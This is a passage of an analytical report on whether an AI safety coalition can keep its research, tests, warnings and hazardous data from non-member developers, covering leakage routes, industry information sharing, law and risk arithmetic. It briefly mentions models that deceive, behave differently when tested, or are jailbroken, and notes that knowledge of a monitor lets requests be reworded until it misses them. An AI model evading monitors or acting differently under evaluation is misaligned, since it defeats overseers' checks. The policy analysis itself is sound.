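The history of published methods is good evidence of how long safety findings take to get out, but very weak evidence of what share get out, because outsiders cannot count the papers that a company never releases. To estimate that share, a coalition would have to ask its prospective members what fraction of their past safety work they published and how much of the total value was in the unpublished part.

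### Open-source release

Code gives outsiders more than a paper does, because they can run it the same day. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released Inspect, its software for building and running evaluations. AISI now offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations alongside it. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its own software because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR, another evaluator, built its testing platform on Inspect. AISI does not say when either organisation adopted Inspect, so the time from release to first outside use is unknown.

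In October 2025 Anthropic launched Petri, a tool it built on Inspect, The Decoder reported. In Petri, one model acts as an auditor and puts the model under test into invented situations, and another model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, which came out about a week before Petri's public release, so the company kept hardly any head start.

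Others quickly adopted Petri. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), AISI, which had supplied the underlying software, had used Petri in recent research by 22 January 2026, less than four months after the launch. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) lists later uses, including an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. That test didn't require Moonshot to join anything. If the evaluators publish their findings, a developer outside the coalition can learn about faults in its own model for free.

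Interpretability tools have spread in much the same way. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, which researchers then try to match with recognisable concepts. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published the approach for language models in September 2023, and Anthropic published a large study in October. Google DeepMind released an improved version in April 2024, and OpenAI followed in June. In October 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai released 256 sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

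The table collects the dated cases.

| Result | First public | Documented use by others | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI (Anthropic) | December 2022 | Google, December 2023 | 12 |
| | | Alibaba, July 2024 | 19 |
| | | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 24 |
| Deliberative alignment (OpenAI) | December 2024 | STAR-1, April 2025 | 4 |
| Inspect (AISI) | May 2024 | Anthropic, October 2025 (others undated) | 17 |
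| Petri (Anthropic) | October 2025 | AISI, by January 2026 | Under 4 |
| Sparse autoencoders | September 2023 | Google DeepMind, April 2024 | 7 |
| | | Fudan University, October 2024 | 13 |

These intervals differ from leakage lags at both ends. Organisations usually start using a method before they write about it, so outsiders were able to use each result sooner than the last column suggests. But the leakage lag begins when the first developer has the result, which may be months before publication. For a result that the members intend to publish, the lag is mostly their wait before publishing, plus a few weeks or months for outsiders to get it working.

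### Staff who change employer

Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. DeepMind was hiring about two researchers or engineers for each one it lost, down from about twelve in 2023. The figures cover AI researchers and engineers generally, and safety researchers may move more or less often.

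Staff turnover can help estimate how long a safety method takes to reach a rival. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people named on the 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had since left the company, a rate of about 11 per cent a year. If 30 people at a company understand a safety method well enough to rebuild it, 10 per cent of them leave each year, and a fifth of those who leave join one particular rival, that rival gains such a person every 20 months on average.

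If four companies of this size share the method, 120 people understand it and the wait falls to five months. The wait depends just as much on the share of leavers the holdout attracts. If only 2 per cent go there, the wait is 200 months if one company has the method and 50 if four do. A large, wealthy holdout will therefore learn the coalition's results through recruitment much sooner than a small one.

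Researchers hired from another lab bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which settings are fragile and which promising ideas failed. They can't lawfully bring the code or the data, and one person may know only part of a large project. A coalition should therefore estimate leakage through hiring separately for each part of a result.

Stricter secrecy may also encourage people to leave. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that DeepMind's recruitment weakened as it tightened its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made it less attractive to scientists. The evidence is weak, because the current and former staff whom Nolan interviewed also mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and the prospect of shares in companies about to go public. But if the effect is real, a rule that delays papers will also cause findings to reach other labs sooner through the people they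 hire.

### Learning from a model's behaviour and outputs

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can study its answers and try to work out the rules behind them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) tests a method for this, which takes pairs of answers, with a record of which one someone preferred, and produces a short list of principles meant to explain the choices. A language model then uses only those principles to choose between the same answers. On one artificial dataset, it matched the original choices 52 per cent of the time with one principle, which is little better than guessing, and 90 per cent with ten. Principles recovered separately from two groups of annotators reproduced only 77 per cent of one group's choices and 61 per cent of the other's.

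An outsider could collect the same kind of data by asking a public model to choose between answers. The outsider would learn roughly which rules the model follows, but little about how the developer got it to follow them, and nothing about the developer's pre-release tests or the systems that monitor the model in use. Inference therefore has a short lag and a small leakage share, which is zero for many evaluations and monitoring tools.

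Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, copies behaviour without anyone having to understand it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines a version of deliberative alignment in which a stronger reasoning model (the teacher) writes examples for a weaker model (the student) to learn from. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers, so an outsider with access to a better model gets better safety data. The study traces the students' remaining unsafe behaviour to the models they started from, which suggests that distillation adds safe behaviour without fully removing the unsafe behaviour already there.

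Distillation can begin the day a model goes on sale. It passes on whatever safe behavior the original model's answers show, but not the understanding a developer needs to fix the next fault. It helps outsiders most with techniques that change how a model responds to users, and may give them most of the benefit of those techniques.

### Disclosure required by law

Some disclosure that began as voluntary is becoming compulsory. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counted twelve developers that had published a safety framework, a policy stating how the company assesses risks, what level of danger would make it act, and what it would then do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a general shift from voluntary commitments to specific requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires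 the largest developers to publish such a framework and report on new models when they release them.

A legal deadline makes the lag before publication easier to predict. Under voluntary commitments, developers have been late. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) describes an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments after it delayed the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

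The documents mainly show outsiders which risks a company tests for, what it found and how it makes decisions. A competitor can copy the list of risks and the decision process, but it would still have to build the tests and safeguards. The California law also lets developers black out trade secrets. Compulsory disclosure therefore adds little to the leakage share for techniques and tools. It matters more for evaluation results, which a coalition could otherwise have reserved for members.

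### Independent rediscovery

Developers work on similar problems with similar tools, so they often find the same things. In the autumn of 2023, for example, two publications on sparse autoencoders came out less than a month apart. AI agents may now make such rediscovery much easier.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each fault, five agents shared a survey of the literature, a forum and a leaderboard. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model on one graphics processor, saw its score on several public benchmarks, and repeated this for up to 48 hours.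 The rules barred agents from copying answers from a stronger model or training on the benchmarks.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, also submitted ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents overtook the best human idea for each fault after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the graphics processors.

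Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But a holdout only needs a fix that works about as well as the coalition's, whether or not its agents are better than human researchers. For faults like these, it may get one in two days for the price of a laptop.

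The agents relied heavily on published work. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods built on the same earlier study, and on power-seeking, 95 per cent used one established family of training methods. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, instead of 29 per cent. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that every published method makes unpublished ones easier to find. A coalition that keeps one result private but publishes the work that led to it may not keep its advantage for long.

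In another experiment, closer to the work of a leading developer, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 by changing only its training data. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit covering all ten faults, against 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audit measured only those ten faults, so the result doesn't mean that an outsider could replace Anthropic's whole process in three days.

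Easy rediscovery also depends on having a way to measure the fault. The agents had several tested benchmarks for each fault, and when Chen and colleagues gave them only one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. For a fault that nobody can yet measure, the agents would have no score to improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, add that much alignment research consists of tasks whose results people find hard to judge. On such tasks, agents could make systematic mistakes that neither they nor their supervisors notice. A holdout might then believe it had reproduced a coalition's result when its own result only looked similar.

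A coalition should now assume that an outsider who decides to look for a fix to a well-measured fault will find one within days or weeks. It should not also count this rediscovery as a leak, because cheap agents already lower the full value of a result to the company, and the same loss would be counted twice.

### Getting a method and using it

A method can be public for years without every developer using it. In 1990 the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal coined the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows, and that firms build it partly by doing their own research. A company with no interpretability researchers can download a sparse autoencoder but may not be able to tell whether the features it finds mean anything.

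Outsiders' weak absorptive capacity usually doesn't make a research club more attractive to them. It limits what they gain from leaked research, but a company that can't use a method as an outsider usually can't use it as a member either. Suppose a method is worth $10 million to a developer with a good safety team but only $2 million to a holdout with a weak one. If the method is public, the holdout gets $2 million whether or not it joins, so the exclusive value of membership is zero. Membership makes a difference only if it supplies what the holdout lacks, such as engineers who help install the method. With that help, the method might be worth $8 million to the holdout, and $6 million of that would be exclusive to members.

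A lack of computing power can be an obstacle in the same way. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study tested each idea in half an hour because the models were small and the tests were short. But some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and testing a fix for those would take many long, expensive runs. Published instructions are of limited use to a developer that can't afford them.

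A developer may also have the staff and computing power to use a method but not want it, because it slows the product down or makes the model refuse more requests. The research then has little value to that developer, whether or not the coalition keeps it secret. The best evidence of whether a holdout would want the research is what it has done with methods that were already free. DeepSeek adopted constitutional AI and found that it improved answers in general, so it would probably value similar techniques. A company that has left Inspect, Petri and the published training recipes unused is unlikely to join for earlier access to similar work.

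## What a coalition can keep for its members

Most safety findings reach outsiders through papers, open code and new recruits, but some of the other things a coalition can offer are much easier to withhold. The table sorts six possible benefits by what keeps outsiders from getting them. The durations are rough judgements.

| What members get | What keeps outsiders out | What an outsider lacks | How long the advantage lasts | What secrecy costs |
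|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how for safety training at scale | It is in people's heads | Working settings, early signs of a failing run, known dead ends | Months to years, until the outsider hires someone or learns by trial | Little, though teaching members takes up senior staff |
| Unpublished test sets | The owner holds back the questions | A score on unseen questions, comparable with other developers' scores | Until the questions leak or models outgrow them | Outside researchers can't find mistakes in the test |
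| Fresh reports of threats and vulnerabilities | They go stale faster than they spread | Time to fix a fault before someone exploits it | Days or weeks for each report | Developers who get no warning stay exposed |
| Hazardous biological or nuclear data | Secrecy law and vetting | Expert knowledge of which requests are dangerous | Years | Secure handling, and often dependence on a government |
| Access to rivals' models and staff | The rival has to agree each time | Tests by people with different methods, with some safeguards relaxed | As long as the arrangement continues | Staff time, and some exposure of commercial plans |
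| Findings about unreleased models | Outsiders can't test the model | Notice of what the next generation of models may do | Months, until release or until the outsider catches up | Members show rivals how far they have got |

### Know-how and unpublished tests

Tacit knowledge of safety training includes how much safety data will make a large model start refusing harmless requests, and how to tell early in an expensive run that something has gone wrong. Even Anthropic's detailed recipe for its advice conversations may leave out such knowledge. An outsider can acquire it by hiring someone who has it or by paying for enough failed runs of its own. Small developers find both difficult, so the advantage lasts longest against them.

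Most of the effort goes into sharing the knowledge. If an engineer has to spend three months at another company to pass it on, teaching the other seven members of an eight-company coalition takes that engineer away from their own employer for 21 months.

Test questions are unusual because they lose much of their value once public. Developers train models on internet text that may include published questions, so a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers. Secrecy therefore protects the test's accuracy as well as the members' advantage. But outsiders can write their own questions or use AISI's free evaluations, so a private set is worth only what it adds to those.

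Unlike most research, a private test can also suffer from crowding. If one member trains on the questions, even by accident, it spoils them for everyone. A coalition can avoid this by having a small staff hold the questions, run them on each member's model and report the results. The staff would have to keep writing new questions, because improving models eventually pass the old ones. OpenAI (2025) described continually updating its safety evaluations to move beyond any that models pass perfectly.

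### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum already runs a members-only exchange of warnings. When it launched in July 2023, its founders gave it the job of setting up secure ways to share information about AI risks. It took until March 2025, including about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers, for all the members to sign an agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

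- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws are faults that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including information about who may be responsible.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example by helping someone develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

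The agreement limits information sharing to member firms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing is voluntary, and recipients may use what they get only for listed purposes such as evaluations, safeguards and safety research. This bars a member from using a rival's report to make its own product more capable, but a breach would be hard to prove when the same engineers work on both safety and capabilities.

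In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum also used the exchange to write guidance and build evaluation datasets for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends.

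The Forum did not publish the number of reports or an example of a fault that a member fixed because of a report, so a holdout would find it hard to estimate what the warnings are worth. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't judge the value of information until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

Warnings make a good club benefit because they lose value quickly. Suppose a report of a new vulnerability loses half its value every week, and outsiders learn all of it after four weeks. By the formula for exclusive value, members keep 94 per cent of the report's value. If a training method also leaked completely after four weeks but took a year to lose half its value, members would keep only about 5 per cent. A single warning may not be worth much, but a company that leaves the exchange immediately loses all the later ones. Expulsion is therefore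 a more serious threat than in a research pool, where former members keep what they have learned.

The Frontier Model Forum does not seem to be using the warnings to recruit members. In February it planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it described its aim as raising safety knowledge across the industry. If non-members get the same reports at the same time, the reports have no exclusive value. Sharing more widely may also make members less willing to contribute. The Forum warned that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear legal liability or a loss of competitive advantage.

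### Sharing information about distillation

By April 2026 some members were also using the exchange to protect their commercial interests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum about distillation by Chinese competitors. They wanted to detect attempts to extract their models' outputs in breach of their terms of service. By comparing what they find, members can learn of attempts on each other's models that a company working alone would not see.

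Here the members get something that protects their revenue. Successful detection would also slow the leakage of safety techniques by the same route.

This benefit would not attract the developers that members accuse of distillation, because they would gain little from a system designed to catch them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' policy brief *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) notes that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation in February, the same month that OpenAI repeated its allegations against DeepSeek. There is also no good public evidence of how well the system works. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that the US companies were still giving warnings in September, but there might have been more distillation without the sharing.

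### Access to rivals' models

A developer can refuse a rival special access to its models and staff at any time. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's commercial API and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards, external to the models, that would have interfered with the tests.

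The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting requests, but they were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests designed to catch models making up facts, they refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI warned against treating the scores as exact comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models better.

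The exercise mostly gave OpenAI a second opinion. The weaknesses that Anthropic found in OpenAI's models, such as sycophancy, were generally ones OpenAI was already working on. OpenAI also valued Anthropic's tests of more unusual situations, including some about whistleblowing.

Both companies published their results, so outsiders could read about the faults for free. VentureBeat reported that the companies thought the findings would help business customers choose between models, which gave them a commercial reason to publish. But outsiders could not have their own models tested with the two companies' internal methods, or test the companies' models with safeguards relaxed. This access also stays valuable longer than any one set of results, because a new model needs new tests. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the results for its older models came out.

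OpenAI and Anthropic arranged this without a coalition. A leading holdout with a good model and a strong testing team could make a similar deal with a member. To keep such access exclusive, a coalition would have to forbid its members from making these deals with outsiders, and might then miss some useful tests. A smaller holdout has less to trade, so the coalition's offer would be worth more to it.

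### Findings about unreleased models

The two companies tested models that the public could already use. Findings about unreleased models are easier to keep from outsiders, who cannot run the tests themselves. A member might discover that its new model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. Another developer could then look for the same fault before its own model reached that level.

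The advantage lasts until the first company releases the model or the outsider's own models catch up. A developer six months behind might get up to six months' warning. The leading developer would get much less, because its own models usually reach each new level first. It would therefore be hard to satisfy, like the United States in the Kyoto simulation.

The leading developer also has the most to lose by sharing. From its report on a new capability, competitors learn that the capability is possible and roughly how far the company has got. The Forum's agreement covers capabilities of concern, but sharing is voluntary, so a member can wait to report one until it releases the model. By then outsiders can test the model too, and the report has lost much of its value as a benefit exclusive to members.

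### Hazardous data and the nuclear classifier

Government agencies hold the information on some of the most dangerous subjects and decide who may see it. Anthropic worked with one of them, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Together they built a classifier, software that sorts text into categories, to identify worrying conversations about nuclear technology.

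NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate possible weapons work from harmless discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, which avoided exposing either classified material or users' conversations.

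Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful test prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Those figures imply that almost three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas real conversations about nuclear weapons are rare. On real traffic, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic found that a second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. A developer that copied only the classifier would have to solve such problems itself.

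Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the plan to share the approach through the Forum. Anthropic described it as a blueprint that "any AI developer can use" to build similar safeguards with NNSA, and did not make Forum membership a condition. Anthropic was offering to share the part it controlled, but a developer would still need NNSA's list and its staff's time, which the agency can refuse. Access to these could remain an advantage for years because nuclear physics changes slowly and secrecy laws protect the details. A coalition could offer that access to members only if the government agreed, and a foreign holdout might not get it even by joining.

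A government can also withdraw its help for reasons unrelated to safety research. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute about its military use. The Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company.

A coalition has more control over hazardous material that its own members produce. The Forum's datasets on biological misuse are an example, and the Forum plans to share other tools too sensitive to publish. Even then, a coalition could not safely offer the data to every holdout that accepted its obligations. It would have to vet recipients, because some might handle the data carelessly.

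### What the law can protect

The law can help a coalition keep some of its results for its members, but none of the three main legal tools stops people from taking their knowledge with them when they leave.

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a member could sue a departing engineer who took code or data to a holdout, but not a holdout that discovered the same method independently. This limit matters more now that AI agents can find fixes for well-measured faults in days. A court can't use the Act to stop someone from taking a job, and it can restrict their work there only on evidence that they threaten to misuse a secret, not just because they know it. A coalition's secrets are also harder to protect than one company's, because more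 people have them and leaks are harder to trace.

A patent applies even to people who invent the same method independently, so a coalition could let members use its patented safety methods for free and charge or refuse everyone else. But a patent application has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing. Approval often takes about two years, and a method that loses half its usefulness every 12 months will have lost three quarters of it by then. Under the US Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank*, carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable, so patents on training methods may not survive a challenge. Even a valid patent is hard to enforce against a company that trains its models in private, and a US patent does not cover training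 done entirely abroad.

Contracts can cover information that would not qualify as a trade secret. Membership terms can require confidentiality and limit how each company uses the results, as the Forum's rules do. But a contract binds only those who sign it. Employees who promise to keep specific information confidential still take their general skills and much of their tacit knowledge with them when they leave.

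Courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, won't enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. English courts may enforce such a contract if its terms are reasonable. If knowledge of a method loses half its value in 12 months, a 12-month ban would halve the value of what a departing employee could bring to a competitor. The ban would also make the employer less attractive to new staff. Companies that try to get around California's rule by agreeing not to hire one another's employees run a legal risk. In 2010 the US Justice Department took action against six technology companies, including Google and Apple, over such agreements.

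Competition law limits what members can share. In 2014 American regulators advised that companies were unlikely to break the law by sharing cybersecurity information. FDD points out that the advice did not cover sensitive business details or information that could affect prices. It argues that this leaves AI companies wary of sharing data about distillation, which may include a lot of user information. The government proposed a national centre for sharing information about AI threats in July 2025, but seven months later an official said there was no timetable for it.

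Competition law may also limit whom a coalition can exclude. In 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news-sharing cooperative of newspapers, because its rules helped members keep competitors out. A safety coalition would be easier to defend if it admitted every developer that accepted the same obligations. This admission policy also suits its purpose, since it is trying to recruit competitors.

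### Why so little of it is research

A coalition can easily withhold most of these benefits because its members have to keep supplying them. New warnings and tests conducted by a rival's staff, for example, depend on continued cooperation, which members can end. A safety method is harder to withhold because, once it is written down, outsiders can use it without further help from the people who found it.

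Outsiders may find some research very hard to get, such as a secret test set or a finding about an unreleased model. But members can keep the finding exclusive only for a while, and the best way to protect the test set is to have someone run it for the members as a service. Outsiders can sometimes get services too. An independent evaluator may test a holdout's model for a fee or even for free, so a coalition's testing service is valuable to members only to the extent that it is better or cheaper than the evaluator's.

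In the invented example with a six-month lag, the holdout would gain by joining if the coalition offered it services worth about $14 million that it couldn't get elsewhere. But services, unlike research, cost more to provide as the coalition grows. If a testing team can examine four models a year, a coalition of eight developers needs two teams to examine one model from each developer per year.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would offer services of this kind. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to a report by The Information relayed in Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The body is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors.

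If the new body also recognised developers that met its standards, it could withhold that recognition from non-members, and no departing employee could take it to a rival. But the recognition would attract a holdout only if customers, insurers or governments asked for it. FINRA doesn't have this problem, because American law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight for their body too, but Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order didn't get enough support within the Trump administration.

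## Whether safety knowledge should be kept from outsiders

When a coalition keeps a safety method from a holdout, the holdout's models stay more dangerous, and if one of them causes a catastrophe, the coalition's members suffer too. Secrecy is worth that risk only if it persuades enough holdouts to join, or if making the knowledge public would do harm.

### One careless developer can endanger everyone

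Economists assume that contributions to most public goods add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. If each family on a low-lying island builds the sea wall along its own land, the island floods when the sea rises above the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when one country deflects an asteroid and saves all the others.

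Discovering a safety method is a best-shot good, because only one laboratory has to succeed. AI Impacts (2016), using a classification from Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, put the technical problem of controlling superintelligent AI in the same class as asteroid defence. But every developer whose models could cause a catastrophe has to use the method, so adoption is closer to a weakest-link good. Barrett's example of a weakest-link good is disease eradication, which fails if the disease survives in one country.

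Hirshleifer showed that people under-contribute less than usual under the weakest-link rule and more than usual under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments. A coalition therefore most needs to discourage free riding while it is paying for research. Once it has a method, withholding it from those who didn't pay hinders efforts to make everyone safer.

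AI safety is not a pure weakest-link good, because the risks from developers other than the least safe one still matter. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats Hirshleifer's rule as the extreme case of a broader "weaker-link" class, in which low contributions count for more than high ones. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, offer a way to quantify this. In their main model, each developer has its own chance of causing a disaster, and a disaster harms them all. The chance of avoiding disaster is the product of each developer's chance of not causing one.

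Suppose two careful labs each have a 1 per cent risk of causing a disaster and a careless lab has a 10 per cent risk. Together they have an 11.8 per cent chance of causing at least one. Halving the careless lab's risk lowers this to 6.9 per cent, while halving one careful lab's risk lowers it only to 11.3 per cent. The coalition would therefore gain most by getting its method to the careless lab outside it.

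Jensen and colleagues also consider a version in which only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. A holdout far behind the leaders then adds little risk, so the coalition loses little by withholding a safety method from it, but withholding one from a leading holdout is still dangerous.

### How many holdouts secrecy has to win over

An invented example shows what secrecy has to achieve. Three labs each carry a 2 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, and two of them form a coalition. Their pooled research produces a method that halves a lab's risk, and the coalition's other obligations halve it again, so each member's risk falls to 0.5 per cent. Risks this small can be added with little error, since three labs at 2 per cent add up to 6 per cent and the exact total is 5.9.

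If the coalition publishes the method, the third lab's risk is 1 per cent outside the coalition and 0.5 per cent inside. If 10 per cent of holdouts like this one would join anyway, the lab's expected risk is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1, or 0.95 per cent.

If the coalition withholds the method, the lab's risk is 2 per cent if it stays outside. Write *q* for the lab's chance of joining to get the method. Its expected risk is then 0.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which equals 0.95 per cent when *q* is 0.7. Secrecy therefore has to raise the chance of joining from 10 per cent to 70 per cent to break even. The members' own risk is the same either way.

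For other figures, let *m* be the fraction of a lab's risk that remains once it uses the method, *o* the fraction that remains after the other obligations, and *p* the chance that the holdout joins if the method is public. The break-even chance is

*q* = (1 − *m* + *p*·*m*·(1 − *o*)) / (1 − *m*·*o*).

The table keeps the 10 per cent chance of joining anyway and the obligations that halve risk, and varies the method.

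| How much the method cuts a lab's risk | Chance of joining that secrecy must achieve |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26% |
| 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 75% | 87% |

The better a method is at preventing catastrophes, the harder it is to justify withholding it. Companies outside the club may also want a better method more, but companies mostly pay for what improves their products or saves them money. The club therefore does best to reserve for members the results that have high commercial value and little effect on catastrophic risk, such as a way to stop a model from refusing harmless requests.

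If the method leaks, secrecy can be worthwhile with a lower chance of the holdout joining. In the earlier example with a six-month lag, outsiders still got 64 per cent of the research's value. If the holdout got the same share of this method's safety benefit, its risk outside the club would be 1.36 per cent, and secrecy would need to achieve only a 48 per cent chance of joining, instead of 70 per cent. But the leak would also make the method less of a reward for joining, so 48 per cent might be no easier to reach than 70 per cent was without the leak.

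The example also assumes that the holdout would use a free method. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that reckless labs may have financial reasons to reject even convincing safety research. If so, publishing or withholding a method would have little effect on them.

### Whether members would carry out the threat

If the holdout has refused to join, releasing the method would still cut its risk from 2 to 1 per cent. A member that would lose $50 billion in a catastrophe would gain $500 million on average from the release. Withholding the method may persuade later holdouts that the coalition is serious, but it has no effect on this one. A holdout that works this out can refuse to join and wait for the members to give in, as the European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union had reason to do in the Kyoto simulation.

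Unlike the three regions, AI companies have a commercial reason to follow through on a threat to withhold safety methods. If releasing the method would cost a member more than $500 million in lost advantage over its rivals, it would rather keep the method secret. The threat is therefore more believable for methods that also improve products than for methods that only prevent catastrophes.

A company bears only part of a catastrophe's harm, so it may also withhold a method that the public would want it to release. A threat to withhold a method can be credible even if withholding it would leave everyone else worse off.

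Members could sign a contract that forbids releasing the research, but they could change it once they all preferred to release. Their researchers might not comply either, since someone who believes a method could prevent a disaster has a strong moral reason to tell the people who need it. After an accident at a holdout, the members would have to explain why they had withheld research that might have prevented it.

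### The reasons for secrecy

Some safety knowledge is dangerous in itself. To check whether a model could help someone build a weapon, evaluators may have to write down facts that a weapon builder would want. Governments already restrict much of this material, for reasons unrelated to recruiting members.

Defences, like test questions, may become less useful once they are public. Someone who knows what a monitor looks for can keep rewording a request until the monitor misses it. A future model might also learn about the monitor from published papers in its training data.

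Cryptographers usually favour publishing how a defence works, so that outsiders can find its weaknesses before an enemy does. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle that a code should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. AI developers can follow this principle for some safeguards by publishing the general design and keeping the exact settings secret. It works less well for a filter with no equivalent of a key, because attackers who know the design can use it to practise.

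The hardest cases are methods that make models both safer and more capable. Constitutional AI, for example, spread partly because it improved answers in general. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on the theory of AI alignment, stopped publishing most of its research because of this overlap. Its director, Nate Soares, explained in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that results would stay internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

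Soares compared two kinds of mathematical advance. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation. It makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't speed up the computer, so there would be no reason to hide an advance like it. An advance like probability theory might be worth hiding, because probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, even though a programmer can now build an image classifier without thinking much about it. MIRI couldn't tell beforehand which kind its own ideas would resemble, and finding out might take years, so it favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

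Some of MIRI's reasons had little to do with dangerous results. Its researchers said they thought more freely in closed meetings, and Soares believed their early, half-finished ideas were of little use to others. He admitted the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders on the same problems, and considered this a real drawback.

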